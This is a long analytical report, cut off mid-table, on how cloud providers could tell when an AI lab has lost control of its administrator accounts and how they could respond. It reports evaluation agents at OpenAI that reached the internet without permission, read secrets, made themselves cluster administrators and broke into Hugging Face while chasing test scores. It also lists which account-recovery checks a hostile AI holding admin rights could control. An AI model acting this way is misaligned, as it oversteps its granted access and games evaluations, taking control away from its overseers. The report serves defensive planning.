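OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the run continue. ExploitGym has models attack software, so the sweep may have looked like part of the test. Teams within the company also seem to have shared information poorly. An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

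If a provider had noticed the sweep and called OpenAI on 27 June, OpenAI would probably have said that the traffic came from an approved test. That answer would have been honest and correct about the traffic's source, but the agents would have kept their administrator rights. A provider therefore can't treat a tenant's innocent explanation as proof that the tenant is in control, even when it has good reason to trust the person giving it.

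OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for alerts from the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning and actions. It expects staff who receive an urgent call about such an alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like this, staff could not let a test continue just because they had traced a port sweep to it. OpenAI is also introducing a common standard for monitoring identities, networks and the control plane across its research systems.

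OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It said this after the event, when it knew what to look for, but the claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. A cloud provider could not ordinarily read what the agents wrote, because a model's reasoning is part of the customer's content.

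### METR's stolen key

METR, one of the two organisations that examined the OpenAI agents' transcripts, took about three weeks to deal with the theft of a key that gave it access to publicly available AI models. An attacker stole the key in March 2026 from a researcher's personal rented server, which a faulty login check had left open to the internet for several days (METR, 2026). The attacker used credits worth about $600,000, an average of about $29,000 a day.

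METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff run evaluations that generate enormous amounts of model output, and they were used to strange errors about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Not every user of its internal dashboard could see when the models' developer was refusing requests for exceeding those limits. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill was growing, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

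METR has dealt with some of this by adding spending alerts where it can and monitoring keys for unusual use. It is harder to deal with staff seeing false alarms every day, and a large laboratory would probably have more such staff than METR did. The loss of a natural spending limit also matters for laboratories. They often reserve whole clusters in advance, so an AI system that ran a copy of a model on machines they had already paid for might add nothing to the bill.

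The theft was much less serious than the loss of an administrator account. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information. METR eventually realised that the extra use was not part of any evaluation, revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and then alerted the developer. This suggests that the developer had not warned METR first, although METR does not say so directly.

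Okta, which sells login software, reports in *signing in without actually signing in* that some AI companies detect this kind of abuse on their own, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. This seems sensible for an individual subscriber, but logging out a laboratory's administrators because of one jump in usage would be a much bigger step.

### What the bill reveals, and how late

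Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published the largest recent collection of evidence on billing in *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run large language models at someone else's expense. Mandiant dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transport during 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, the researchers found charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations "before access was revoked".

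In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests to AI models in under eight hours. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* links these requests to a loss of nearly $1 million, which would mean about $2 a request. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the two figures separately, so the loss may have built up over a longer period. Either way, the victim could have lost a large sum before an accountant saw an invoice.

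The provider has the usage data as an intruder's requests arrive, but it may have no reason to object to them. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* notes that the provider treats such requests as normal use and charges the customer for them, and that an invoice is sometimes the first sign of a break-in. A spending alert would help, but it too goes off only after the intruder has begun using the service.

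Changes in the control plane can give an earlier warning. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder switched on AI services that the victim had never enabled. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes the researchers' account of one group that tried to create more keys and enable services in its victims' accounts, quickly running up more than $100,000 in charges. TechRadar also says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but this figure does not come from the passages it quotes. Google's researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident, Sugue reports. This is good advice for a retailer but of little use to a laboratory that runs such services every day.

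The security firm CrowdStrike found a similar order of events in an intrusion in May 2026. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes how the attacker could not at first use the victim's AI models, then gained wider permissions and completed the steps needed for access. The attacker next sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until an automatic rate limit slowed the activity. The limit took effect without anyone having to decide whether the customer was compromised. A laboratory would probably negotiate much higher limits, which would protect it less.

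A compromise is also harder to detect from spending when the customer is large. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose AI costs rose about 455-fold in two days after someone apparently stole their key. That increase could not be mistaken for ordinary growth. But for a hypothetical laboratory that spends $5 million a day on computing, the same $82,000 over two days would raise costs by less than 1 percent.

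Billing data may also be better for detecting thieves than for detecting an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The thieves in these cases wanted as much model output as they could get, often to resell it. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get better test scores, and their most serious steps on 19 July, such as reading secrets and becoming cluster administrators, needed very little computing.

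### What one alarm is worth

If compromise is rare, most of the alerts from even a very accurate alarm can be false. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tenant-days is compromised, where a tenant-day is one customer's activity on one day. Suppose also that an alarm goes off on 95 percent of compromised tenant-days and 0.1 percent of the rest. Over a million tenant-days, 100 are compromised, and the alarm goes off on 95 of them. It also goes off on about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The provider therefore gets about 1,095 alarms, of which about 9 percent are real.

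The provider then runs a second check with a likelihood ratio of 20, meaning a positive result is 20 times as likely for a compromised tenant as for a sound one. For example, the check might be positive for 80 percent of compromised tenants and 4 percent of sound ones. It would then be positive for 76 of the 95 real alarms and about 40 of the 1,000 false ones, so about 66 percent of the positive results would be real.

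| | Tenant-days | Alarm goes off | Second check is also positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 100 | 95 | 76 |
| Sound | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 40 |
| Chance of compromise | 0.01% | about 9% | about 66% |

The same calculation is shorter using odds. The odds of compromise start at 1 to 9,999. The alarm is 950 times as likely on a compromised day as on a sound one (95 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so it raises the odds to 950 to 9,999, or about 0.095 to 1. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 66 percent (1.9 divided by 2.9).

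A negative result would be only partly reassuring. The check misses 19 of the 95 compromised tenants and clears about 960 of the uncompromised ones, so a tenant that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of being compromised. That is nearly 200 times the chance before the alarm went off, so a provider would be wise to keep watching the tenant.

The results depend heavily on the starting figures. A laboratory's sudden jobs might set off false alarms on 1 percent of days when it is not compromised, ten times the rate in the example. An alarm would then mean only about a 1 percent chance of compromise, and a positive second check would raise it to about 16 percent. The provider might instead know that the laboratory was testing a new model's ability to attack computer systems, and put the starting chance at 1 in 1,000. With the original false-alarm rate, an alarm would then mean about a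 49 percent chance of compromise, and a positive second check would raise it to about 95 percent.

Under the original figures, a provider with 1,000 tenants would have about one false alarm a day and a real one roughly every ten days. A small team could investigate that many. Whether a 66 percent chance of compromise justifies stopping a tenant's machines depends on how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

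### Why the second check must be independent

The provider may multiply by 20 only if the check still distinguishes compromised tenants from sound ones among those that have set off the alarm. Suppose the alarm reacts to a sudden rise in computing use, and the provider then checks whether the tenant's bill has risen too. Almost every honest laboratory that started a large job would fail this check, as would almost every compromised one. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the chance of compromise would remain at about 9 percent. A provider that treated the bill as new evidence would count the same event twice and wrongly put the chance at 66 percent.

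An intruder can also make a check unreliable by controlling the source of its information. For example, once agents held the sensor credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, a provider relying on that tool could not have been sure that its readings were true. An email from the tenant's administrator reporting no problems would be even less reliable if the administrator's account were the one under suspicion.

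Evidence from a separate organisation is much harder for the same intruder to falsify. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found both the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store and the same outside account. The two companies had found the same details from different records, so coincidence was very unlikely.

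In May 2026, an outsider warned METR that hackers were targeting its systems, and METR turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. Separately, an independent researcher told METR about a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw.

A cloud provider could use a complaint from a company under attack in the same way, or compare the tenant's account of its work with traffic measured on the provider's own equipment. It could also telephone someone at the laboratory out of band, but it would first have to confirm that person's identity and authority to speak for the laboratory. The person should be able to examine more than the laboratory's first explanation, or the call might repeat the mistake of 27 June.

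All of this takes time, and a provider may have very little during an intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports another case that Google described in September, in which attackers broke into an organisation's cloud environment and used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. A provider that began looking for the right telephone number only after the alarm could easily spend much of that time on the search.

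## Whom should the provider believe when instructions conflict?

Suppose a woman calls a provider's support desk and says she heads security at an AI lab. She says an AI system is using her colleagues' credentials and the provider must stop the lab's machines at once. Ten minutes later, an administrator with valid credentials writes through the account's support page that the caller is an impostor and that a shutdown would ruin a training run worth millions of dollars.

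The provider's staff would probably favour the administrator, because their systems accept his credentials and they have never met the caller. But if she is telling the truth, his credentials are worthless as evidence. Calling the laboratory back might not help if the staff get the number from the account settings, which an administrator can often change.

### Identity, authority and free action

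The provider needs to know whether the caller is who she claims to be, whether she is authorized to give this order for the laboratory, and whether she is acting freely and with accurate information. It should ask the same questions about the administrator.

A passport or a call to a known number can help the provider confirm who a caller is, but the caller's authority depends on what the laboratory has decided. A laboratory's real head of security may have no power to stop its main training run. In common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, someone whom a company has presented as its representative can generally bind it, even if its internal rules say otherwise. If a laboratory tells its provider in advance who may request a shutdown, the provider can therefore establish a caller's authority much more easily.

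People can also dispute who has authority when everyone's identity is clear. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within a week the company had agreed to take him back. If the two sides had sent a cloud provider conflicting orders during the dispute, the provider could not have decided whom to obey by verifying their identities.

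An administrator can prove her identity and authority and still give the wrong order because she believed a forged message from her manager. So can a head of security alarmed by fabricated alerts. The provider can ask each of them what they saw and where, and compare the answers with its own records. Threats against them are harder to discover, because a frightened person may deny being threatened.

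### How AWS, Microsoft and Google return a lost account

The three largest cloud companies all have procedures for customers who lose access to their top-level account. They designed these mainly for forgotten passwords, broken phones and departed staff.

AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM* explains how the owner of a root user can regain access after losing her second login factor. She enters the root user's email address and password, and AWS emails a link to that address. After she follows the link, AWS calls the account's primary contact number, and she uses the phone's keypad to enter a six-digit number shown on the AWS website. She can then sign in and replace the lost device. If she has also forgotten the password, she can reset it through the same mailbox.

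This works well for an honest employee who has lost her phone. It is weaker against an intruder with administrator rights, who can change the primary contact number. The laboratory's own staff usually control the mailbox too. AWS's *Troubleshoot issues with the root user* advises a customer who has lost access to a corporate mailbox to ask the company's IT administrators for help, which is poor advice if an AI system is using those administrators' credentials.

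A customer who can't use the email address or the telephone must contact AWS support. According to AWS's *Required Documentation for MFA Removal & Email Change* (2025), she needs government photo identification and an affidavit notarized in person or online. To change the account's email address, she must also prove a link to an address on the account, for instance with a lease, a utility bill or a bank statement. AWS does not accept employee cards or its own invoices. Refusing invoices seems wise, because an intruder could probably download them from the account.

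AWS does not list a board resolution, or any other evidence that the person is authorized to act for the company, among these documents. Its reviewers may well ask large customers for such evidence. In an older help page for companies whose administrator has left, AWS suggests first asking that person for the credentials, and says this is mandatory if the account uses a personal email address. This advice would be of little use to a company in a dispute with its administrator.

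Once a tenant removes a member account's root credentials, nobody can recover that account's root password, so a large tenant can limit this problem to its management account.

A Microsoft customer whose only global administrator cannot sign in must get a support request to Microsoft's Data Protection team. According to CIAOPS's *My kingdom for a global admin login* (2024), a first-hand account of one recovery, the team first asks the customer to change a record in the domain name system (DNS), which directs internet traffic and email for the customer's domain. Only someone who controls the domain can make this change. But if the customer manages its DNS from inside the locked tenant, honest staff can't make the change and the team needs another method.

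The procedure can be slow. Bjørkmo (2026) asked for help on Microsoft's public forum after several days without access, and a moderator replied that the Data Protection team would email or call. Amjad P (2025), in *Locked out of Microsoft 365 tenant*, reported passing the DNS check promptly but still having no access after nearly a week. These are complaints from individual customers, and a laboratory with its own account manager would probably get help sooner. Even so, the agents at OpenAI did everything described earlier for 19 July in less than a day.

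Microsoft also offers a newer form of recovery for staff accounts. It compares the photograph on a government identity document with a live image of the person's face, then matches the name with the account. This is stronger than a code sent by email, but it is a weak check on the customer's administrators, because they must set the service up inside the tenant beforehand (Microsoft, 2026) and they maintain the names it uses.

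Google Cloud customers manage their top-level administrators through Google Workspace or Cloud Identity. To restore access to an administrator's account, Google first sends a code to its recovery email address or phone number. If the account has neither, Google asks for a new DNS record and may also ask questions about the account, though the person doesn't have to answer all of them correctly. If this fails, support staff can take over, but they also ask for proof that the person controls the domain, and a new DNS record can take up to 24 hours to appear.

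Google's procedure for an employee who can't reach any administrator comes closest to dealing with a dispute. The employee signs in, proves control of the domain and asks to be made a super administrator, the highest role. Google contacts the existing administrators and promotes the employee if they are inactive and do not respond. Otherwise, it can give the administrators the employee's contact details. An AI system using an administrator's account could presumably block the request by replying, and any contact details Google passed on would identify the employee.

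| Provider | Step | Could a hostile administrator control it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Link to the root user's email address | Yes, with control of the company's email |
| AWS | Call to the primary contact number | Yes, by changing the number |
| AWS | Photo identification and notarised affidavit | Not through the account, but the documents could be forgeries |
| Microsoft | DNS record | Yes, with control of the domain's settings |
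| Microsoft | Identity document and live face check | Possibly, because administrators set up the service |
| Google | Code to a recovery address or telephone | Yes, with control of either |
| Google | DNS record | Yes, with control of the domain's settings |
| Google | Promotion of another employee | Yes, by answering Google's message |

Most of these steps show that a person controls a mailbox, phone number or domain. An AI system with wide administrator rights might control all three, even if the honest head of security has no control over any of them.

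### Checks that an intruder would find harder to pass

A laboratory could give its provider a list of people authorized to report a compromise, with telephone numbers that don't run through the laboratory's systems. The provider would store the list where no tenant administrator could edit it. When someone called, the provider would hang up and call that person's number on the list, which would stop most impostors, even those imitating a listed person's voice. The provider would also need to protect the list against quiet changes, for example by telling everyone already on it about a new name and waiting several days before accepting it.

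Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends at least two emergency accounts, with credentials that staff can reach only when several people authorise it. Microsoft also suggests protecting the hardware keys for these accounts, small devices that prove to a login system that their holder is present, by keeping them in fireproof safes at separate locations. An AI system can't open a safe, so it would have to persuade somebody to do it. CIAOPS recommends regularly testing that the account works and still has the permissions it needs.

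Microsoft designed these accounts mainly for outages and mistakes, and recommends exempting at least one from needing a second login factor so that it works when the login service fails. The accounts are also inside the tenant, where a hostile administrator could presumably disable them. To prepare for a dispute, the customer would do better to register the hardware keys with the provider and use them only to prove who is asking for help.

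The head of security could also visit the provider's office and meet someone who already knows her. A meeting is good evidence of identity, and if she leaves her phone and laptop outside, an AI system can't coach or threaten her during the conversation. She could still be acting on false beliefs. Getting there might take hours, so a meeting works better for deciding whether to restore access than for asking the provider to stop an attack.

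A member of the laboratory's board could settle who has the authority to instruct the provider, particularly if executives disagreed. An outside trustee, such as a law firm appointed by the laboratory, could do the same with less risk of taking sides, and would need no access to the laboratory's machines. But neither a director nor a lawyer is likely to know whether an unusual administrator account is legitimate, so they would be more useful for identifying whose instructions to follow than for establishing what happened.

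The table sets these checks against the four ways in which a laboratory can lose an administrator.

| Check | Stolen credentials | Identity created by the AI system | AI agent with rights the laboratory granted | Deceived or pressured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a registered contact | Effective | Effective | Effective if a person answers for the agent | Effective only if the contact is someone else |
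| Offline hardware key | Effective | Effective | Effective if the agent cannot use the key | Weak, because she may fetch the key herself |
| Meeting in person | Effective | Effective | Effective, since a person must attend | Stops remote pressure but not a false belief |
| Quorum approval | Effective unless the intruder controls enough approvers' accounts | The same, if nobody can add approvers alone | Effective if the agent has no vote | Good against one deceived person, weaker against a shared deception |
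| Board member or trustee | Effective | Effective | Can withdraw the agent's authority | Helps if they have separate information |

Stolen credentials and invented identities are the easiest to expose, because no real employee gave the orders. If the orders come from an AI agent, the laboratory's management has to say whether it still wants the agent to act. A deceived administrator is by far the hardest case, and only another person with different information is likely to help.

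### Quorum approval and its limits

Since June 2025, AWS has offered Multi-party approval, a form of quorum approval, for certain protected backups (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, when someone requests a protected operation, AWS holds it and emails the approvers, who vote on a separate website. A team that protects backups has 3 to 20 approvers, at least two of whom must approve. The team must also approve changes that the Multi-party approval administrator requests, which makes it harder for one hostile administrator to replace the approvers.

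If an intruder took over a laboratory's main account, the laboratory could use multi-party approval to recover by creating a clean account elsewhere and having the team approve access to the backups from there. But AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only a few protected operations, which involve these backups and the keys of a payment service. The product does not require a second person to approve the creation of an administrator or the deletion of a training cluster, and a team cannot use it to order a suspension. AWS adds that it may not suit operations that must happen immediately.

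Under the original design, administrators of AWS's staff login service could reset an approver's credentials, or change how the approver signed in, and then vote in that person's place. Since an update in February 2026, AWS has emailed the approver a six-digit code, which the approver has ten minutes and up to three attempts to enter (AWS, 2026). This closes the gap if the mailbox is secure. A laboratory whose approvers all use company email may have only moved the weakness to its email system.

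Approvers also have to be reachable. AWS treats an approver who has failed to respond in two or more votes as inactive, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test votes that show whether people can be reached. A laboratory would benefit from holding one outside working hours, such as on a Sunday morning.

The size of the approval team affects both safety and speed. Suppose the provider has a 70 percent chance of reaching each approver within half an hour, an AI system has a 10 percent chance of deceiving or impersonating each one, and all these chances are independent.

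| Rule | Chance of reaching enough approvers | Chance that the AI system wins enough votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 78% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.9% |

On these figures, requiring three approvals from a team of five is faster and safer than requiring two from a team of three. A laboratory might require two of five approvals for an urgent precaution and three of five for restoring access. But the chances would not be independent if all five approvers relied on the same chat system or the same false dashboard. One convincing forgery could then deceive most of them, so the laboratory may want approvers who work in different places and get their information from different systems.

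### What impersonation and persuasion can achieve

Arup, a British engineering company, lost about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) to impersonators in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected fraud. The employee was then reassured by a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. According to the Hong Kong police, fraudsters had fabricated the other people on the call. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

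The fraudsters did not need to break into Arup's systems, because a real employee with the authority to do so made the payments. The fraudsters were people using AI, not an AI system acting alone, but the case is still a good reason not to treat a video call as proof of identity, even when several familiar faces appear on it. Calling head office on a known number before paying would probably have prevented the loss.

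The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from a larger and much more careful study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), though it did not involve impersonation of anyone the participants knew. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

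The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political conversation. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

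Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Slowing it down cut the checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

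In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. These effects on behaviour are probably more relevant to an administrator than changes in political opinion, but the stakes were much lower than control of a laboratory.

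These results don't measure how likely a trained administrator is to break a security rule. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, talked to strangers and lost little or nothing by changing their minds. An administrator could lose her job, and she can ask a colleague for advice. The study also gives only slight evidence of how much expertise would help. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the topic and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

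The experiments may also understate the risk. The AI did not pose as anyone's manager or threaten anyone, and a forged message from a manager can work without a persuasive argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would matter little here, because an administrator needs only a few minutes to grant a permission.

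The provider's support staff are as exposed to persuasion as the laboratory's administrators, since they too must choose between competing messages. A tired engineer could easily prefer the side that answers every question immediately and at length. Providers could reduce this danger by requiring checks that staff may not waive, however good the argument, and by moving any dispute from written chat to telephone calls with registered contacts. Slowing the exchange should remove some of an AI system's advantage, but staff could still be persuaded, because the debaters changed minds at human speed too.

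### False reports of compromise

If a telephone call could stop a laboratory's machines, some people would make false reports. A competitor might call to delay a product, and an extortionist might threaten to call every week until the laboratory paid. An AI system could also report the legitimate security team as intruders so that the provider would lock the team out and leave the AI system's access in place.

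Checking identity would stop most outsiders, but not a registered contact who is angry with her employer and requests a shutdown for reasons she knows are false. She is who she claims to be, has authority to make the request, and is not being coerced. Requiring a second person to confirm the request would help. Recording her name would also help deter her, since she would probably lose her job and might face a lawsuit.

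The provider should also distinguish requests to stop activity from requests for access. If it mistakenly lets an intruder recover a root user, the intruder gains control of the whole account. An impostor who gets a cluster isolated gains no new access and can only cause delay, so the provider can accept weaker proof for isolation, as long as the restrictions apply equally to both sides. It should not remove a named administrator merely because another has accused him.

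### Making containment easy and restoration hard

A provider could combine these ideas in one rule. If one registered contact asked for help and the provider reached that person by a return call, it would temporarily isolate a chosen network, refuse deletions and block new administrator identities. Restoring normal access would need approval from several registered people, and permanent deletion would need both that approval and a meeting in person. If the administrator objected, the provider would keep the restrictions in place and immediately contact other registered people.

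The argument for this rule is that a short isolation costs much less than a full suspension, so it is justified at a lower chance of compromise. Suppose that isolating a cluster for four hours costs a laboratory $2 million in lost work, and would prevent a $100 million loss if the report were true. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance of a real compromise is above 2 percent ($2 million divided by $100 million). If a week's full suspension costs $40 million and prevents the same loss, the chance has to be above 40 percent. The single alarm in the earlier example, with a 9 percent chance of compromise, would justify the isolation but not the suspension.

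Under this rule, the 3 a.m. caller would probably get the help she needed if she were genuine. The provider would call her registered number, isolate the network within minutes, and then look for other contacts to confirm her story. The hostile administrator could protest but not lift the restriction. If the caller were an outside impostor, the real head of security would answer the return call and deny having asked for anything, and the training run would continue.

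A dishonest or deceived contact would do more damage. The provider would isolate the cluster at her request, and the laboratory would lose work until enough of her colleagues had approved ending the isolation. That might take an hour on a weekday, or most of the day on a Sunday. The laboratory could limit repeated abuse by requiring two contacts for any second request within a month, but this would also slow the response to a second real attack.

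The rule depends on keeping false requests rare. If the provider isolated clusters for anyone who phoned, and fewer than 1 in 50 calls were genuine, the policy would cost more than it saved, based on the figures above. This is the main reason to require registered contacts even for isolation, the easier step.

The effects of containment also can't always be reversed. The provider can reconnect a network in seconds, but a training run may have failed in the meantime, and the laboratory's paying customers may have lost a service they needed. If a hospital relied on that service, a false request could hurt people who had no part in the dispute. The laboratory would need to decide beforehand which systems one person may isolate, and keep important public services in a separate group that takes two people to disconnect.

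It is also hard to decide whether the restrictions should expire automatically. If they expired after four hours, an AI system could wait, or try to keep the approvers from reaching one another until then. If they never expired, a false report could keep the laboratory offline for as long as its approvers were unavailable. It seems better to keep the restrictions in place and require the provider to work steadily through the list, ending with the board member or trustee, who could appoint new approvers after an in-person meeting.

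Making deletion hard also has a drawback, because a laboratory may have good reason to destroy every copy of a dangerous model before anyone steals one. But if the provider has blocked the network and stopped anyone from reading the stored files, waiting a day adds little risk, whereas deleting the wrong files on an impostor's orders could destroy years of work. Waiting is riskier if the intruder may also control the provider's equipment, because the provider could then no longer rely on its own blocks while it waited for the approvers.

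## Would a provider be willing to cut off an AI laboratory?

Even if a provider believes the laboratory's head of security, it has to decide whether suspending the laboratory's service is worth the risk to its own business. Standard contracts generally allow a suspension without requiring one, and the laboratory may be among the provider's largest customers. The provider would probably act quickly if the intruder threatened the provider's own systems or other tenants. If the danger were mainly to the laboratory or to outsiders, the provider would have good commercial reasons to wait for instructions from the laboratory's management or a government.

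### How much money is at stake

The best public figures concern Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 before listing its shares. The figures for SpaceX, which rents out computing capacity through its AI subsidiary, come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Those for Google and Amazon come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which gives Bloomberg's estimates of their stakes before the listing.

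| Provider | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Provider's stake in Anthropic | How the agreement can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | None known | Either side may give 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | At least 6.6% | Mostly non-cancellable, except for a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
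| Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | About 9%, plus notes it could convert into more shares | The same |

SpaceX is the provider that depends most on Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that an unnamed customer, identified by Bloomberg's source as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, or roughly $100 million a day.

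A short suspension might cost Google or Amazon little revenue. Anthropic has to pay them a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity, and if its spending with Google falls short it "must pay Google the difference", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The providers risk more if they refuse to lift a suspension that turns out to be unjustified, because Anthropic might then be able to leave the contract. They therefore have a stronger reason to correct a mistaken suspension quickly than to avoid any risk of making one.

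From early 2027, Anthropic could leave SpaceX without proving a breach. But SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC on 1 June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The lawyers were explaining why SpaceX had not filed the agreements, so they had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. Their claim is still believable while AI chips are scarce, although the monthly fee has more than doubled since then and a replacement customer would now be harder to find.

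Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services and keep a fee. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A provider that stopped the machines running Claude could therefore interrupt a product it sells to thousands of its own customers, and would have to explain the interruption to them.

### Owners that are also competitors

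A provider that owns part of a laboratory shares in its losses. With a 9 percent stake, Amazon would indirectly bear about $9 million of every $100 million that Anthropic lost, whether Amazon had suspended it by mistake or failed to stop an intruder. The stake therefore gives Amazon a reason to avoid both errors. It gives Amazon much less reason to protect outsiders, because their losses reduce the stake's value only if they sue Anthropic or stop buying from it.

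These providers also develop models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that its providers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) describes reports that the providers increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor. A provider might be too ready to believe that its rival had lost control, because the rival's customers could move to the provider's models during the shutdown.

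Rivalry could just as easily make a provider hesitate. If Google suspended Anthropic on evidence that later proved weak, many people would suspect sabotage. Competition authorities have also already taken an interest in Anthropic's ties with the cloud companies. Google's lawyers would therefore probably want more evidence to suspend Anthropic than to suspend a retailer. A written request from the laboratory would largely solve this problem, but only if Google were sure who had sent it.

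### SpaceX's reported right to take back its machines

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May 2026 that the company would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the formal announcement did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

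If the right exists, it would fit an AI system that was attacking people outside the laboratory, but it would fit much less well if the system were quietly using an administrator's account to copy a model from one rented machine to another. The 90-day exit would be too slow in either case, because the intrusions described earlier took hours or days. SpaceX presumably has a separate right to suspend service in an emergency, but its terms are not public.

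Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the machines back, which is that SpaceX might need the capacity itself if computing became very scarce. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" in that case, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae.

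A company with one dominant leader might act faster than one that needs several committees to agree. But Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" three months before the deal, so the laboratory might find it hard to tell whether a cutoff was a security measure or a sign that he had changed his mind about the deal. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated an 80 percent chance that the deal would survive two years, and his doubts were about Musk.

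### Reputation and the safety of other tenants

The shared-responsibility model does not protect a provider from bad publicity. Rich (2024), in *The Cloud Shared Irresponsibilities Model*, argues that the public will partly blame a provider for any customer's breach, even if the customer caused it. His example is Snowflake, a data-storage company named in headlines about thefts from Ticketmaster and Santander, although the attackers apparently got in through customer accounts that required only a password.

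Rich also argues that a breach affecting most of a provider's tenants could destroy its business. Both claims are an analyst's opinions, not measurements, but the second seems hard to dispute. A provider that saw an AI system trying to cross from one tenant's machines into another's would be defending its own survival by cutting off the customer, and even a $100 billion contract would not be a good reason to wait.

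A provider's reputation for reliability matters too. Customers run their businesses on rented machines because they expect the machines to stay available, and mistakenly shutting down a famous laboratory would worry all of them. A provider also gets little public credit for a suspension that works, because nobody sees the damage it prevented.

### How providers have behaved before

No public case involves a provider cutting off a laboratory whose administrators were compromised. The closest recent cases are two decisions by Microsoft and one accident at Google Cloud.

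| | Israeli military unit, 2025 | Nayara Energy, 2025 | UniSuper, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Microsoft | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
| Trigger | A newspaper report | EU sanctions | A setting that Google's staff had left blank |
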